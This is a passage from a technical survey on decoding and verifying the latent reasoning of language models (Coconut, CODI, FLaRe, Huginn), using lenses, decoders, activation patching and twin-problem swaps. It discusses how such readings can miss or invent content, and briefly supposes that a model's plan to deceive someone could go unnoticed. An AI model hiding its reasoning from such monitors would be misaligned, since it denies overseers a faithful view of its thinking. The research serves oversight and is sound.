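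Overfitting is another risk. GSM8K solutions average about 3.3 steps, so 1,000 problems supply roughly 3,300 pairs of vectors. The 8-billion-parameter models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and a matrix of that size can usually fit 3,300 pairs perfectly. Only the similarity on problems excluded from training would show that the map had found a general relationship.

High similarity also doesn't guarantee that a latent thought is useful. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) compared five variants of a model that reasons about images in latent tokens. Variants whose tokens were closer to their visual targets tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. The sample is small and covers only one kind of model, but it shows that higher similarity can accompany lower accuracy. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7% of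 answers, so even a perfect reconstruction might describe content that most answers don't need.

### Training a language model to describe the thoughts

A language model could in principle learn to answer questions about a thought in ordinary sentences, but it would have to be trained on correct descriptions of what thoughts mean, and nobody has those. Backtracking search needs only a known solution, and a linear map needs only matched written steps.

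iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an informal experiment in training a decoder on the latent thoughts of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. No correct descriptions of those thoughts existed, so the decoder learned three substitute tasks: predicting how removing a step would affect the answer, predicting the final answer early, and recovering the question from the thoughts and the answer. Its readings were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it output "72", the final answer to the problem.

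The blogger attributes this to the training tasks, which all involved the final answer, so the decoder learned to extract the answer well but learned little about the steps. This was one attempt with one small model, and better tasks might work. Still, this decoder would have scored well on a test of only the final answer, and the same could happen with any trained decoder.

### Building the decoder first

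The FLaRe system of Ouali and colleagues works without descriptions of the thoughts by fixing their meaning in advance. An encoder compresses a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder with 3 billion parameters learns to rebuild the solution from them. A third model then learns to produce the vectors from the question alone. The decoder rebuilds 99.1% of new solutions exactly when the encoder supplies the vectors.

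The vectors from the third model are only approximately right. Ouali and colleagues prepare the decoder for this by corrupting its training examples. They replace about 30% of the encoder's input tokens at random and add noise to half of the resulting vectors, but still train the decoder to write the original solution. This makes the whole system more accurate and the decoder more likely to correct small errors in a thought.

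The system's accuracy in reconstructing known solutions is a poor predictor of how well it will do on new questions. In an early version, increasing the number of vectors from eight to 32 raised exact reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4%. But the share of decoded solutions with the right answer fell from 53.2% to 32.3%, because the third model had to get more detail right. Across 66 versions of the encoder and decoder, the correlation between the two measures was −0.12.

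Ouali and colleagues compared FLaRe with other latent models in a reading test on GSM8K. All the models are based on Llama-3.2-1B, and one of them, PCCoT, refines 24 latent thoughts in parallel. A question passes if every intermediate result in the reference solution appears in the reading in the right order. For FLaRe, the complete values must appear in the decoded equations. The other models have no decoder of their own, so the test uses the logit lens's top token at each thought, which has to match only the first token of a result.

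| Model | Questions passed (%) |
|---|---|
| FLaRe, after its first training stage | 46.0 |
| FLaRe, after its second training stage | 48.6 |
| CODI | 38.5 |
| Coconut | 19.1 |
| PCCoT | 7.8 |
| Model without latent thoughts, read at six pauses | 3.8 |

Random values passed at most 0.3% of the time. The results for FLaRe and CODI are far above both controls, so their readings depend on what the models computed. The ranking is harder to interpret because it compares a large decoder that writes whole equations with a lens that gets one token per thought. These percentages also cover all questions, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main figures cover only correct answers.

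About half of the questions passed for FLaRe, but the readings that failed weren't necessarily wrong. After the second stage, 62.6% of its decoded solutions ended in the right answer, so at least 14% of the readings reached it without showing all the reference steps in order. Some of those may describe another valid solution.

There is good evidence that FLaRe's decoder isn't simply solving the problems itself. When it writes equations, it sees the eight vectors and not the question. Ouali and colleagues varied how many times the third model refined those vectors, and the share of decoded solutions with the right answer rose from 36.6% after one refinement to 62.6% after 20. The decoder was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the thought. (The decoder can also write its solution in ordinary sentences, but for that it does receive the question. Names and units in that version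 may have nothing to do with the thought.)

In the same experiment, the model already answered 56.7% of questions correctly after one refinement. So on at least a fifth of the questions, the model was right but the decoder's reading ended in a wrong answer. Some of the model's correct answers in these cases probably came straight from the question, since it scores 39.3% with no thought. In others, the model may have used a rough thought that the decoder couldn't read.

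### Details that the decoder invents

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the linear-map study, replaces continuous thoughts with tokens from a special vocabulary of 10,000 codes. The researchers create the codes by turning written solutions into images, compressing the images and grouping similar pieces together. One of their models writes an average of 6.5 codes per GSM8K problem, compared with about 127 tokens for a version that reasons in text. A separate decoder expands the codes into sentences.

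The decoded arithmetic in the examples is often right, but the details around it are wrong. For a problem about someone who runs nine 60-metre sprints a week, the decoder gives the correct number, 540, but in miles instead of metres. It also changes names, turning Eliza into Ethan and Tom into Sarah. When two people share 90 slices of pizza, it calculates 90 / 2 = 45 but gives 45 as the number of people at the party.

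Chang and colleagues consider such errors trivial because the calculation survives, but one of their own examples contains a more serious error. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. Asked how many years it takes to start making money, the model correctly answers 1. The reading multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135, then multiplies 135 by 12. It never mentions the number of lemons, and its calculation doesn't support the answer. These individual cases don't establish how often such errors happen.

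With so few codes, the decoder has to invent some details. A choice among 10,000 codes carries at most 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits. That isn't enough to specify every name, unit and number in a typical solution, so the decoder fills in the rest from what it learned in training. The decoder also receives only the codes, while the model, at later positions, can attend to the hidden states it computed when processing those codes. The decoder's output can therefore include details the model didn't represent and omit details it did.

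A wrong name does little harm in a grade-school arithmetic problem, but who does what to whom could be the most important part of a plan to deceive someone. Readers can't tell from a fluent sentence which words came from the hidden state and which the decoder added. Researchers could estimate the decoder's contribution by giving it random codes, or codes from another problem, and counting how often it still writes something that seems to fit.

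Training can make this harder to judge. Chang and colleagues reward their model when a second language model reaches the right answer from the question and the decoded text. This reward raises accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%. However, the second model can solve some problems from the question alone, so incorrect text can still earn the reward. FLaRe's second training stage keeps only thoughts whose decoded solutions end in the right answer. Both methods may make thoughts easier to read, but they also favour thoughts that produce convincing readings, so a convincing reading is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

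## Testing a reading by intervening on the model

Researchers can test a reading by changing what it describes. Suppose the reading is that state 4 in Coconut's puzzle-time problem holds 40, the minutes spent on sudokus, and that the answer depends on it. Changing that 40 to 50 should then change the answer from 70 to 80 and update any later state that holds the total. Changing something irrelevant, such as the name of the person doing the puzzles, should not change the answer. The reading passes only if both predictions hold. Without the second check, researchers could mistake general damage to the model for evidence about the 40.

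### What each kind of edit can show

Researchers can intervene on the question, on a whole state or on part of one.

| Intervention | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the question | Change eight sudokus to ten | The decoded value changes as it should | Whether the answer used that state |
| Swapping a state | Insert the state from a run with ten sudokus | The state's contents affect the answer | Which contents did so, if the two runs differ in several ways |
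| Removing a state | Delete it, or insert an average state | Whether the model can manage without it | What it held, and whether the model normally uses it |
| Editing a direction | Change only the part of the state thought to encode 40 | That part can affect the answer | Whether the edited state resembles any the model produces by itself |

Removing a model's thoughts and swapping in thoughts from another question can give very different impressions of what the thoughts do. After its first training stage, FLaRe answers 55.3% of GSM8K questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 47.4% when Ouali and colleagues substituted an average thought, to 40.6% when they removed the thought, and to 5.9% when they used a thought from another question. Removal alone suggests that the thoughts add about 15 points. The swap shows that the model also relies on wrong thoughts, and then misses most of the questions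 it could have answered from the question text alone.

### Checking decoded steps with edited questions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe use edited questions in their procedure for recovering an unknown solution, which they call forward chaining:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in a thought as the result of a step, and list every calculation with two or three of the available numbers that gives this result.
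2. Pick one candidate calculation. Make three edited questions, each with a new value for a number that the calculation depends on, and work out what the result should become in each.
3. Run the model on the edited questions and check whether the highest-ranked whole number in the same thought is the expected one. If too few checks pass, try the next candidate.
4. Find the earliest step that produces the model's final answer. Work backwards from there, adding the steps that supplied its inputs. The trace counts as verified only if every step in it does.

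In the medals problem, where Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has five fewer, CODI's third latent thought showed 17. The procedure found two candidate calculations, 5 + 22 − 10 and 22 − 5. The table compares each calculation's prediction with what the thought showed after each edit.

| Edit to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Thought showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
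| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The wrong candidate passed one of its three checks, and the right one passed all three. But two of the right candidate's checks changed the 22, and the wrong candidate would have passed those too, so only the change from 5 to 6 distinguished the two. The last step of the trace, 39 × 10 = 390, passed two of its three checks, so the whole trace counts as verified if the rule requires one or two passes, but not if it requires three.

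Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran forward chaining on 460 GSM8K test problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, they recovered a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one check, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% figure is hard to rely on, since passing one check would have been enough to accept 5 + 22 − 10. The procedure also tries candidates in turn until one passes, and there is no baseline for how often a deliberately wrong step would pass.

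The rate for the same model was up to 62 points lower on wrong answers, which are the ones that most need explaining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong, so a missing trace could serve as a warning. The model may instead be less stable on these problems and calculate differently after a small edit, in which case the check would fail even if the original reading was right.

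Changing the base model from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B lowered Coconut's rates by up to 49 points. CODI's rates with the two base models were within 8 points of each other, and its intermediate results still tended to be the highest-ranked whole number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the method may depend on training with written solutions, and that it could fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

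Forward chaining is a good test of the decoder, because a decoder that always returned 17 or matched the right number by coincidence would fail. It is a much weaker test of whether the answer depends on the thought, because editing the question changes every other copy of the number too. If CODI calculated 17 in its third thought but never used it, every check would still pass.

The procedure also edits only numbers that belong to the proposed step, so it doesn't check whether the decoded value stays the same when an unrelated number changes. In the medals problem, it edited the 10 only because the wrong candidate included it.

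The method needs a problem with a short list of possible operations and one definite result per step. Every number must be a single token and differ from the others. Each step must also depend on something in the question that researchers can edit, which rules out steps based entirely on the model's general knowledge. Logic problems are also hard to test this way, because many steps may have the same result, "true" or "false". Most of what an overseer would want to read, such as a plan or a judgement about the user, doesn't meet these conditions.

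### Restoring states in a corrupted run

To test whether the answer depends on a state, researchers have to change the state while keeping the question the same. Aswal and colleagues use causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model answers the original problem. In the corrupted run, it answers a partner problem with a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but inserts a state saved from the clean one. If the answer depends on that state, the output should move back towards the clean answer.

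They compare the model's full probabilities for the next token, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The indirect effect of a state is

IE = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

where both divergences are from the clean run. An IE of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, 0 means it did nothing, and a negative value means it made the output less like the clean one.

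For example, suppose the clean run gives 70 a probability of 0.9 and 24 a probability of 0.1, and the corrupted run gives the reverse. The divergence between them is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

If the patched run gives each answer 0.5, its divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

The IE is then 1 − 0.37/1.76 = 0.79, although the model still doesn't favour 70. A high IE therefore doesn't mean the patch restored the original answer.

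The table below gives the IE for the GPT-2 models on arithmetic, calculated from the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues report. Calculating the IE for each problem and then averaging could give different values. Pause-as-thought is their control without feedback, and the perturbed-curriculum model is their control with mixed training stages.

| Model | Best single thought | All thoughts | All question positions |
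|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Perturbed curriculum | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CODI | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Pause-as-thought | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

In Coconut, restoring the thoughts recovers more of the clean output than restoring the question does. For CODI, it is less clear which recovers more, because the question does in these averages but the thoughts do in Aswal and colleagues' layer-by-layer results. Pause-as-thought scores 0.43 without feeding any hidden state back, so even a sizeable effect does not necessarily come from the feedback.

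On graph problems, restoring all of Coconut's thoughts gives an IE of only 0.07, compared with 0.90 for restoring the question. Restoring the last thought alone recovers as much as restoring all six. In the Llama version, restoring Coconut's thoughts sometimes pushes the output further from the clean run. On arithmetic with Llama, restoring the state at the marker that ends latent reasoning gives an IE of 0.73, while restoring all of Coconut's thoughts gives 0.20. Someone who read only the thoughts in that model would probably miss much of what determines its answer.

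These results support Aswal and colleagues' view that models use their thoughts to different degrees, but the results don't test any particular reading. An unrelated problem differs from the original in its numbers, wording and required calculation, and restoring the original's whole state restores all of these at once. A test of whether a state holds 40 should use a partner problem that differs only in the number of sudokus.

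### Editing only the sensitive directions

Aswal and colleagues also edited part of a thought and left the rest alone. For each thought position, they calculated the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, which is the direction in which a small change to the thought would raise the loss fastest. They collected these gradients over many problems and kept the smallest set of perpendicular directions that captured 95% of their combined energy, or squared size. These directions span a gradient subspace. If the columns of a matrix B are the directions and h is the thought, the edited thought is

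h' = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

The term B Bᵀ h is the part of the thought h that lies inside the subspace. An α of 0 deletes that part, 1 leaves it unchanged, and higher values amplify it. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, α = 0 gives (0, 4) and α = 2 gives (6, 4). The control was the same edit in a random subspace with the same number of directions.

The next table shows how deletion affected the GPT-2 models' accuracy on arithmetic. Each hidden state has 768 dimensions.

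| Model | Directions deleted, average | Accuracy before (%) | After deleting sensitive directions (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 127 | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| Perturbed curriculum | 122 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| CODI | 36 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 142 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

In Coconut, about a sixth of the dimensions account for nearly all of the thoughts' contribution to accuracy. This result is persuasive because deleting the same number of other directions, chosen at random, lowers accuracy by only about one point. Aswal and colleagues got nearly the same results when they calculated the gradients from the model's own answer instead of the correct one.

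The result for the perturbed-curriculum model is the most informative. Deleting these directions cut the model's accuracy to 9.9%, although removing its thoughts entirely had raised it to 39.1%. Damaged thoughts misled the model, whereas without any thoughts it could use another method.

On graph problems, deleting the sensitive part of a thought had almost no effect, so the evidence comes from amplifying it. This changed 0.2% of Coconut's answers at α = 10, 17.2% at α = 50, and 34.4% at α = 100, compared with 1.2% for random directions. The sensitive part normally makes up 2.6% of a thought's length, so multiplying it by 100 makes it 2.6 times as long as the original thought. The random part would typically start at around 12% of the thought's length and so end up even longer. The size of the edit therefore can't explain why the sensitive directions changed so many more answers.

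Amplification is much less informative on arithmetic. At α = 5, amplifying the sensitive directions changed 48.2% of Coconut's answers, while amplifying random directions changed 60.2%. Amplification that strong seems to disrupt the model regardless of direction.

A gradient subspace shows where a thought affects the answer, but it has no label such as "40" or "minutes". To test a reading, researchers would need to edit a direction it identifies and show that the output changes as predicted. Aswal and colleagues cite one case in which readable directions suggested a strategy, but interventions on those directions did not support it.

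The same problem limits the edits that Chang and colleagues made in their study of the linear map. They moved an early thought slightly in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer, and 24.1% of answers changed. Rotating the thought towards a state that supported the answer changed 21.5%. In both cases, they started with the desired answer and looked for a change that would favour it. The results show that the thoughts can steer the model, but the edits would work just as well if nobody had decoded the thoughts correctly.

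### Swapping thoughts between twin problems

Ouali and colleagues come closer to testing a reading. Their twin test changes one number in a question so that the answer changes too. In one problem, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model must work out how old he will be in three years, which is 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8 and the answer is 19. They run the model on the twin, save its latent thought, and insert that thought while the model answers the original question. If the model answers 19 instead of 21, its answer follows the inserted thought rather than the question.

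The 824 pairs come from GSM8K problems, using only numbers that appear once in the question and are used in only one step. All the models are based on Llama-3.2-1B. The last column covers only pairs where the model solves both problems without a swap, so we know the inserted thought leads to the right answer for the twin.

| Model | Twin's answer (%) | Original answer (%) | Neither (%) | Twin's answer when the model solves both (%) |
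|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 7.3 | 29.5 | 63.2 | 19.2 |
| PCCoT | 27.7 | 20.8 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3 | 15.0 | 47.7 | 76.1 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7 | 8.7 | 51.6 | 91.4 |
| Written reasoning | 97.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 99.9 |

Most of FLaRe's "neither" answers come from bad thoughts rather than ignored ones. In at least 96% of those cases, the model also gets the twin wrong when answering it normally. The last column is therefore the better measure of dependence. FLaRe's second training stage raised accuracy but lowered the figure in that column from 91.4% to 76.1%, so training for correct answers can weaken the link between thought and answer.

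Chang and colleagues also moved whole sequences of thoughts from one problem to another, and only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they moved written reasoning. They still interpret the result as a transfer of reasoning plans, because 48.3% of the swaps moved the model towards the donor's answer by their measure. But if each swap moves the model either towards that answer or away from it, we would expect about half to move towards it by chance. Swaps between twin problems are easier to interpret, because the question and the inserted thought disagree about only one number.

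Ouali and colleagues then combined the swap with a reading. For pairs in which the edit changes an intermediate result, they decoded the inserted thought and checked whether it showed the twin's values. They used FLaRe's own decoder for FLaRe and the logit lens for the others.

| Model | Reading shows twin's values (%) | Answer follows twin (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
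| PCCoT | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 |
| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |

Researchers can estimate from these figures how often a reading misses something the answer depended on. When FLaRe's answer followed the twin, the reading showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time. For CODI and PCCoT, it showed them only about 40% of the time, so the logit lens missed most of the cases in which the thought determined the answer.

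The reverse comparison is less favourable to FLaRe. When its reading showed the twin's values, the answer followed the twin about half the time, compared with 65% for CODI. This probably understates how much FLaRe's answers depend on those values, because the thought often had the right intermediate result but a later step went wrong. For Coconut, the answer followed the twin 14% of the time. Its thoughts often contain readable values that have little influence on the answer.

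The twin test still swaps the entire thought. Changing Ann's age from 9 to 8 may also change the thought's values for her brother's current age, his future age and anything else the model derives from them. If the model then answers 19, the thought influenced it, but the model could have either added 3 to the brother's current age of 16 or taken the 19 directly from the thought. Telling these apart would require a thought that contains the 16 but keeps everything else from the original run.

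### Why an intervention can mislead

Backup circuits, which can hide the effect of removing a thought, are less of a problem when researchers restore states in a corrupted run. If either of two copies of the 40 is enough to produce the answer, deleting one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run can bring the answer back. If the answer depends on both the 30 and the 40, and each is in a different state, deleting either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one may do little. Researchers therefore need to test both deleting and restoring, on groups of states as well as single ones.

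Inserting a wrong value into the latent thought also helps, because the route through the thought then disagrees with the route directly from the question. If the inserted value is 50 and the model can calculate 40 from the question, the answer shows which value had more influence. Even when the answer is based on 40, the model may have used the thought but given it less weight, which the probabilities of the possible answers can reveal.

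Another objection is that an edited state may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so the model's response shows how it handles damage. In the Llama version of Pause-as-thought, amplifying the sensitive directions changed almost no graph answers until a sudden jump at α = 100. Aswal and colleagues suspect the jump is an artefact of this kind. Even a state from a real run can be unnatural in its new setting. For example, a thought about an 8-year-old Ann does not normally follow a question about a 9-year-old Ann.

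Researchers can reduce this problem by using small edits, donor problems that differ in one detail, and random edits of the same size. They can also edit the question itself, so that every state comes from an ordinary run, and compare the results. If changing eight sudokus to ten in the question and swapping in the matching state both change the answer from 70 to 80, damage is an unlikely explanation, because a random disturbance might stop the model from answering 70 but would rarely make it answer exactly 80.

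The hardest objection to answer is that several explanations can fit the same result. Changing 22 to 23 raises the result by 1 under both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10, so repeating that test would not separate them. Edits inside the model have the same problem. If replacing a state changes the answer from 70 to 80, the state might hold the 40 minutes spent on sudokus, or it might already hold the total. Researchers can test this with a donor in which the sudokus take 50 minutes and the crosswords take 20, so the total is still 70. If the state holds the sudoku time, inserting the donor's state into the original run should give 30 + 50 = 80. If it holds the total, the answer should stay at 70.

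No finite set of tests rules out every alternative explanation, and Aswal and colleagues treat influence on behaviour as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a mechanism. These limits are a reason to make narrower claims. An experiment can establish, for a stated set of problems, that "replacing this 40 with 50 changes the answer to 80". Many such results, along with failed attempts to find a better explanation, are needed to support the broader claim that "the model solves the problem in these three steps".

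### A minimal protocol

Forward chaining, causal tracing and the twin test each supply part of a reasonable minimum standard. A full test would need more runs of the model than any of them, but every step covers a mistake that the others can miss:

1. **Write down the prediction first.** Name the state, the content and the expected change in later states and in the answer. Add at least one rival explanation that predicts something different.
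2. **Test the decoder with edited questions.** Change numbers that the proposed step depends on and numbers that it doesn't. Count how often deliberately wrong steps pass.
3. **Change the state and keep the question.** Use a donor problem that differs only in the content under test, then check the later states as well as the answer.
4. **Make an edit that should have no effect.** Swap in a state from a problem with the same value but a different name, and separately change random directions by the same amount.
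5. **Look for backups.** Edit states in groups, and both corrupt them in a clean run and restore them in a corrupted one.
6. **Repeat everything on matched controls.** Include one without feedback and one with a different curriculum, and check whether they give the same readings and respond to the edits in the same way.
7. **Report rates for correct and incorrect answers separately.** Give the share of readings that failed the intervention and the share of successful interventions that the reading had missed.

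## Reading models whose number of loops varies

To run any of these tests, researchers must know which state to examine. That is easy in a model that always has six latent thoughts, but a recurrent-depth model may run 4 loops on one token and 40 on the next. A reading that passes every test at loop 4 could be wrong at loop 40.

A decoder has *coverage* if its false-alarm and miss rates stay low at every loop the model may run, including loops researchers did not use to fit it. It must also indicate when further loops would not change the result. Otherwise, a person can't tell a final result from an intermediate one that later loops would change.

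When a model can stop looping early, the current token may attend to the states of earlier tokens that stopped after only a few loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* compared eight looped models, all run without early stopping. It warns that less refined earlier tokens could cause errors in later ones. A decoder tested only on full-length runs may therefore encounter unfamiliar states when a model stops early.

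### Where a state can go

With more loops, a state can converge, cycle or drift, and it can also lose a correct result that it once held.

A looped model is easiest to read when its state converges, because a decoder that works at one late loop should also work at the next. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* counted a token as settled if its state's last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first. In Huginn and two other models that receive the encoded text at every loop, 98% to 100% of tokens settled. In Ouro, which receives the text only once, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in the 2.6-billion-parameter base model, but only 10% to 19% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The criterion is lenient, since a state whose steps have shrunk to a fifth of their original size can still move a long way over dozens of loops.

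A cycling state can make the same decoder right at one loop and wrong at the next. In the simplest case, the state after k loops is

z_k = z* + (−r)^k u

where z* is the state at the solution, u is the initial distance from it, and r is a number below 1. Each loop flips the state to the other side of z* and brings it slightly closer. Suppose the solution state should read as 40, the first reading is 50, and r is 0.95. The next two readings are 30.5 and 49.0. A probe fitted only at even-numbered loops would learn to subtract the excess, which would make it even more wrong at odd-numbered ones. The swing takes about 90 loops to shrink to 1% of its original size, compared with seven if r is 0.5.

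In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found this alternation in FPRM, a small puzzle-solving model that stops when its state stops changing. In HRM, another puzzle solver, the state spirals towards the solution. Park and Rusch prove that a slowly fading oscillation can make the rest of the state settle just as slowly. When they removed the oscillation once, near a solution, FPRM settled sooner and gave the same answer. But when they kept suppressing it before the answer had stabilised, accuracy fell. A decoder that averages neighbouring loops to cancel the oscillation could discard part of the state that the computation still depends on.

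Drift tends to make a decoder gradually worse. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* applied the model's own output layers after each loop and checked how well they predicted the next word of the prompt. As on MMLU, the smaller base Ouro model got worse beyond its four training loops, and in one test its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% by the sixth. Apart from a drift common to all heads, each attention head's behaviour changed from loop to loop in nearly the same way on every prompt. A fixed correction for each loop might therefore help a decoder, but fitting corrections on six loops would not provide one for the seventh.

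More elaborate decoders can work across fewer loops. A Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an intermediate state would alter a later one, and uses that estimate to translate the state into words. According to the same study, Wang and Reid found that such a lens failed at Ouro's loop boundaries and worked for only about two loops in Huginn.

### When a computation has settled

A model's state can settle before its answer does, or long after. In Huginn, nearly all states settle, but the top-ranked token changes an average of 1.4 to 1.7 times along the way. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* found that only 33% of Huginn's answer tokens had reached their final choice after the first loop, and that reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops. In the Ouro models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens had reached their final choice after one loop, even though many states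 in the smaller model were still moving at the end.

These averages include many easily predicted tokens, so they may not describe the few tokens where the hard reasoning happens. They are also calculated in hindsight, because researchers have to run every loop to know after which one a token stopped changing.

The learned exit gates in Ouro and LoopUS do not mark the moment of decision. In runs of six loops, Ouro's gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top token had stopped changing. In LoopUS, a converted language model that ran for 20 loops, the delay was 16.6 loops. A late signal is still safer than an early one for a person waiting for a final reading.

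A jointly trained gate controls how much training each loop gets, so it also affects what there is to read. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* separated this effect from the choice of when to stop by training small models on modular arithmetic with up to ten operations and at most six loops. Some models learned a gate. Others were trained with fixed weights on each loop's error that favoured early loops, and stopped when the gap between the top two answers was large enough.

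The fixed-weight models reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops, compared with 2.8 for models with a simple gate and 3.6 for those with a more complex one. New gates fitted after training, with the models frozen, worked well on a fixed-weight model but brought no improvement on one that had learned with a gate, which suggests that joint training had produced less useful intermediate states. Two models with the same architecture but different halting objectives can therefore have readable answers at different loops, so a decoder validated on one needs new tests on the other.

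In one fixed-weight model, movement of the hidden state was a poor signal for when to stop looping. A rule that waited for the state to stop moving used an average of 5.80 of the six loops and was 99.5% accurate, while a confidence rule averaged 1.26 loops and was 100.0% accurate. On Ouro, neither the gate nor the best simple rule was consistently better. The simple rule was more accurate in five of 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, but many of the differences were small.

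All these stopping rules are judged by the answer. A model may have the right next word and still be computing something that later tokens will use, so a settled answer doesn't prove that the reasoning has finished.

### Conflicting readings of Huginn

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to write only the answer. They ran 16 loops and decoded the state after each of the four repeated layers with both the logit lens and the coda lens, which first passes the state through the two layers that Huginn normally applies after its last loop.

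The results depended on both the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Anyone using only one lens would see numbers appear and disappear within every loop. The coda normally receives only the fourth layer's output, which probably explains why the coda lens fails on the other layers.

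Lu and colleagues then looked for steps in 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly, using the most readable layer for each lens. If the model worked out 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 + 1 = 7, the 6 should rise in the rankings before the 7. On average, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer ranked higher. They noticed that the two switched order at around the sixth loop in most examples, but did not investigate further.

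Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, got more encouraging results from the same model. They used the coda to decode Huginn's steps on six similar problems. Three of the problems appear below, with the top five tokens at each step. Huginn got the first two right and the third wrong.

| Problem | Step 16 | Step 32 | Step 48 | Step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3 × 2) + 1 = 7 | −, 1, 3, 2, 4 | 6, 1, 5, 7, 4 | 6, 1, 7, 5, 9 | 7, 1, 6, 5, 9 |
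| (7 + 2) − 4 = 5 | −, 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 5, 1, −, 7, 4 | 5, 7, 9, 1, − |
| (8 − 2) + 2 = 8 | −, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 4, 1, −, 5 | 6, 4, −, 5, 8 | 6, 4, 8, −, 1 |

In the first problem, the intermediate result 6 leads before the answer does, as we would expect if the model reasoned step by step. In the second, the intermediate result 9 never leads. In the third, the model seems to get stuck on 8 − 2 = 6. Du and colleagues claim only that the correct digit rises and stabilises when the model succeeds, and tends not to when it fails. This is compatible with Lu's results, which also show the answer rising.

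The task can't explain much of the difference, because both groups used the same kind of sums. The layer and the lens can't explain much of it either, because Du and colleagues applied the coda to the output of the repeated block, which ends with the fourth layer, and Lu's group found that combination readable.

The number of loops might matter. Du and colleagues define a step as one pass through the block, so Lu's runs should have ended at what Du calls step 16. At that step, all six of Du's problems produce the same five tokens, which therefore contain no information about the individual sums, while Lu's runs had already produced correct answers. If "step" in these examples meant a single layer, steps 16 to 64 would correspond to loops 4 to 16, and the two studies would cover the same range. The examples fit this meaning better, but it contradicts the paper's definition.

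The two groups also summarise their evidence differently. Lu averages across problems, which could hide an order that exists in each one if the answer overtakes the intermediate result at different loops, such as loop 5 in one problem and loop 11 in another. Du presents six selected examples, which can't show how often that order occurs. The examples also lack a control, which they need because the digit 1 leads at step 32 in four of the six, whatever the sum. A count over all 67 of Lu's problems, comparing the intermediate result with an unrelated digit, would be more informative than either. So far, there is good evidence that Huginn's answer becomes readable over the loops, but only anecdotal evidence that its intermediate results do.

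Du and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from Huginn's states whether its answer would be correct. With all 32 states, a classifier ranked a correct run above an incorrect one about 99% of the time on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 81% of the time on Python programming. But they trained a new classifier for each number of states, so the experiment doesn't show that one decoder works at every depth. Using the classifier to choose among sampled runs raised SVAMP accuracy from 51.7% to only 53.8%, so much of the classifier's success may come from recognising which questions Huginn can answer.

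### What the output layer cannot see

The logit lens and the coda lens both reuse parts of the model's output path, so they miss any information those parts discard. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, study one example, the size of the hidden state. Many models rescale a hidden state to a standard size before turning it into word scores. The states (3, 4) and (300, 400) point in the same direction, so after rescaling they give the same prediction and the same training loss. The loss at that loop therefore doesn't control the state's size.

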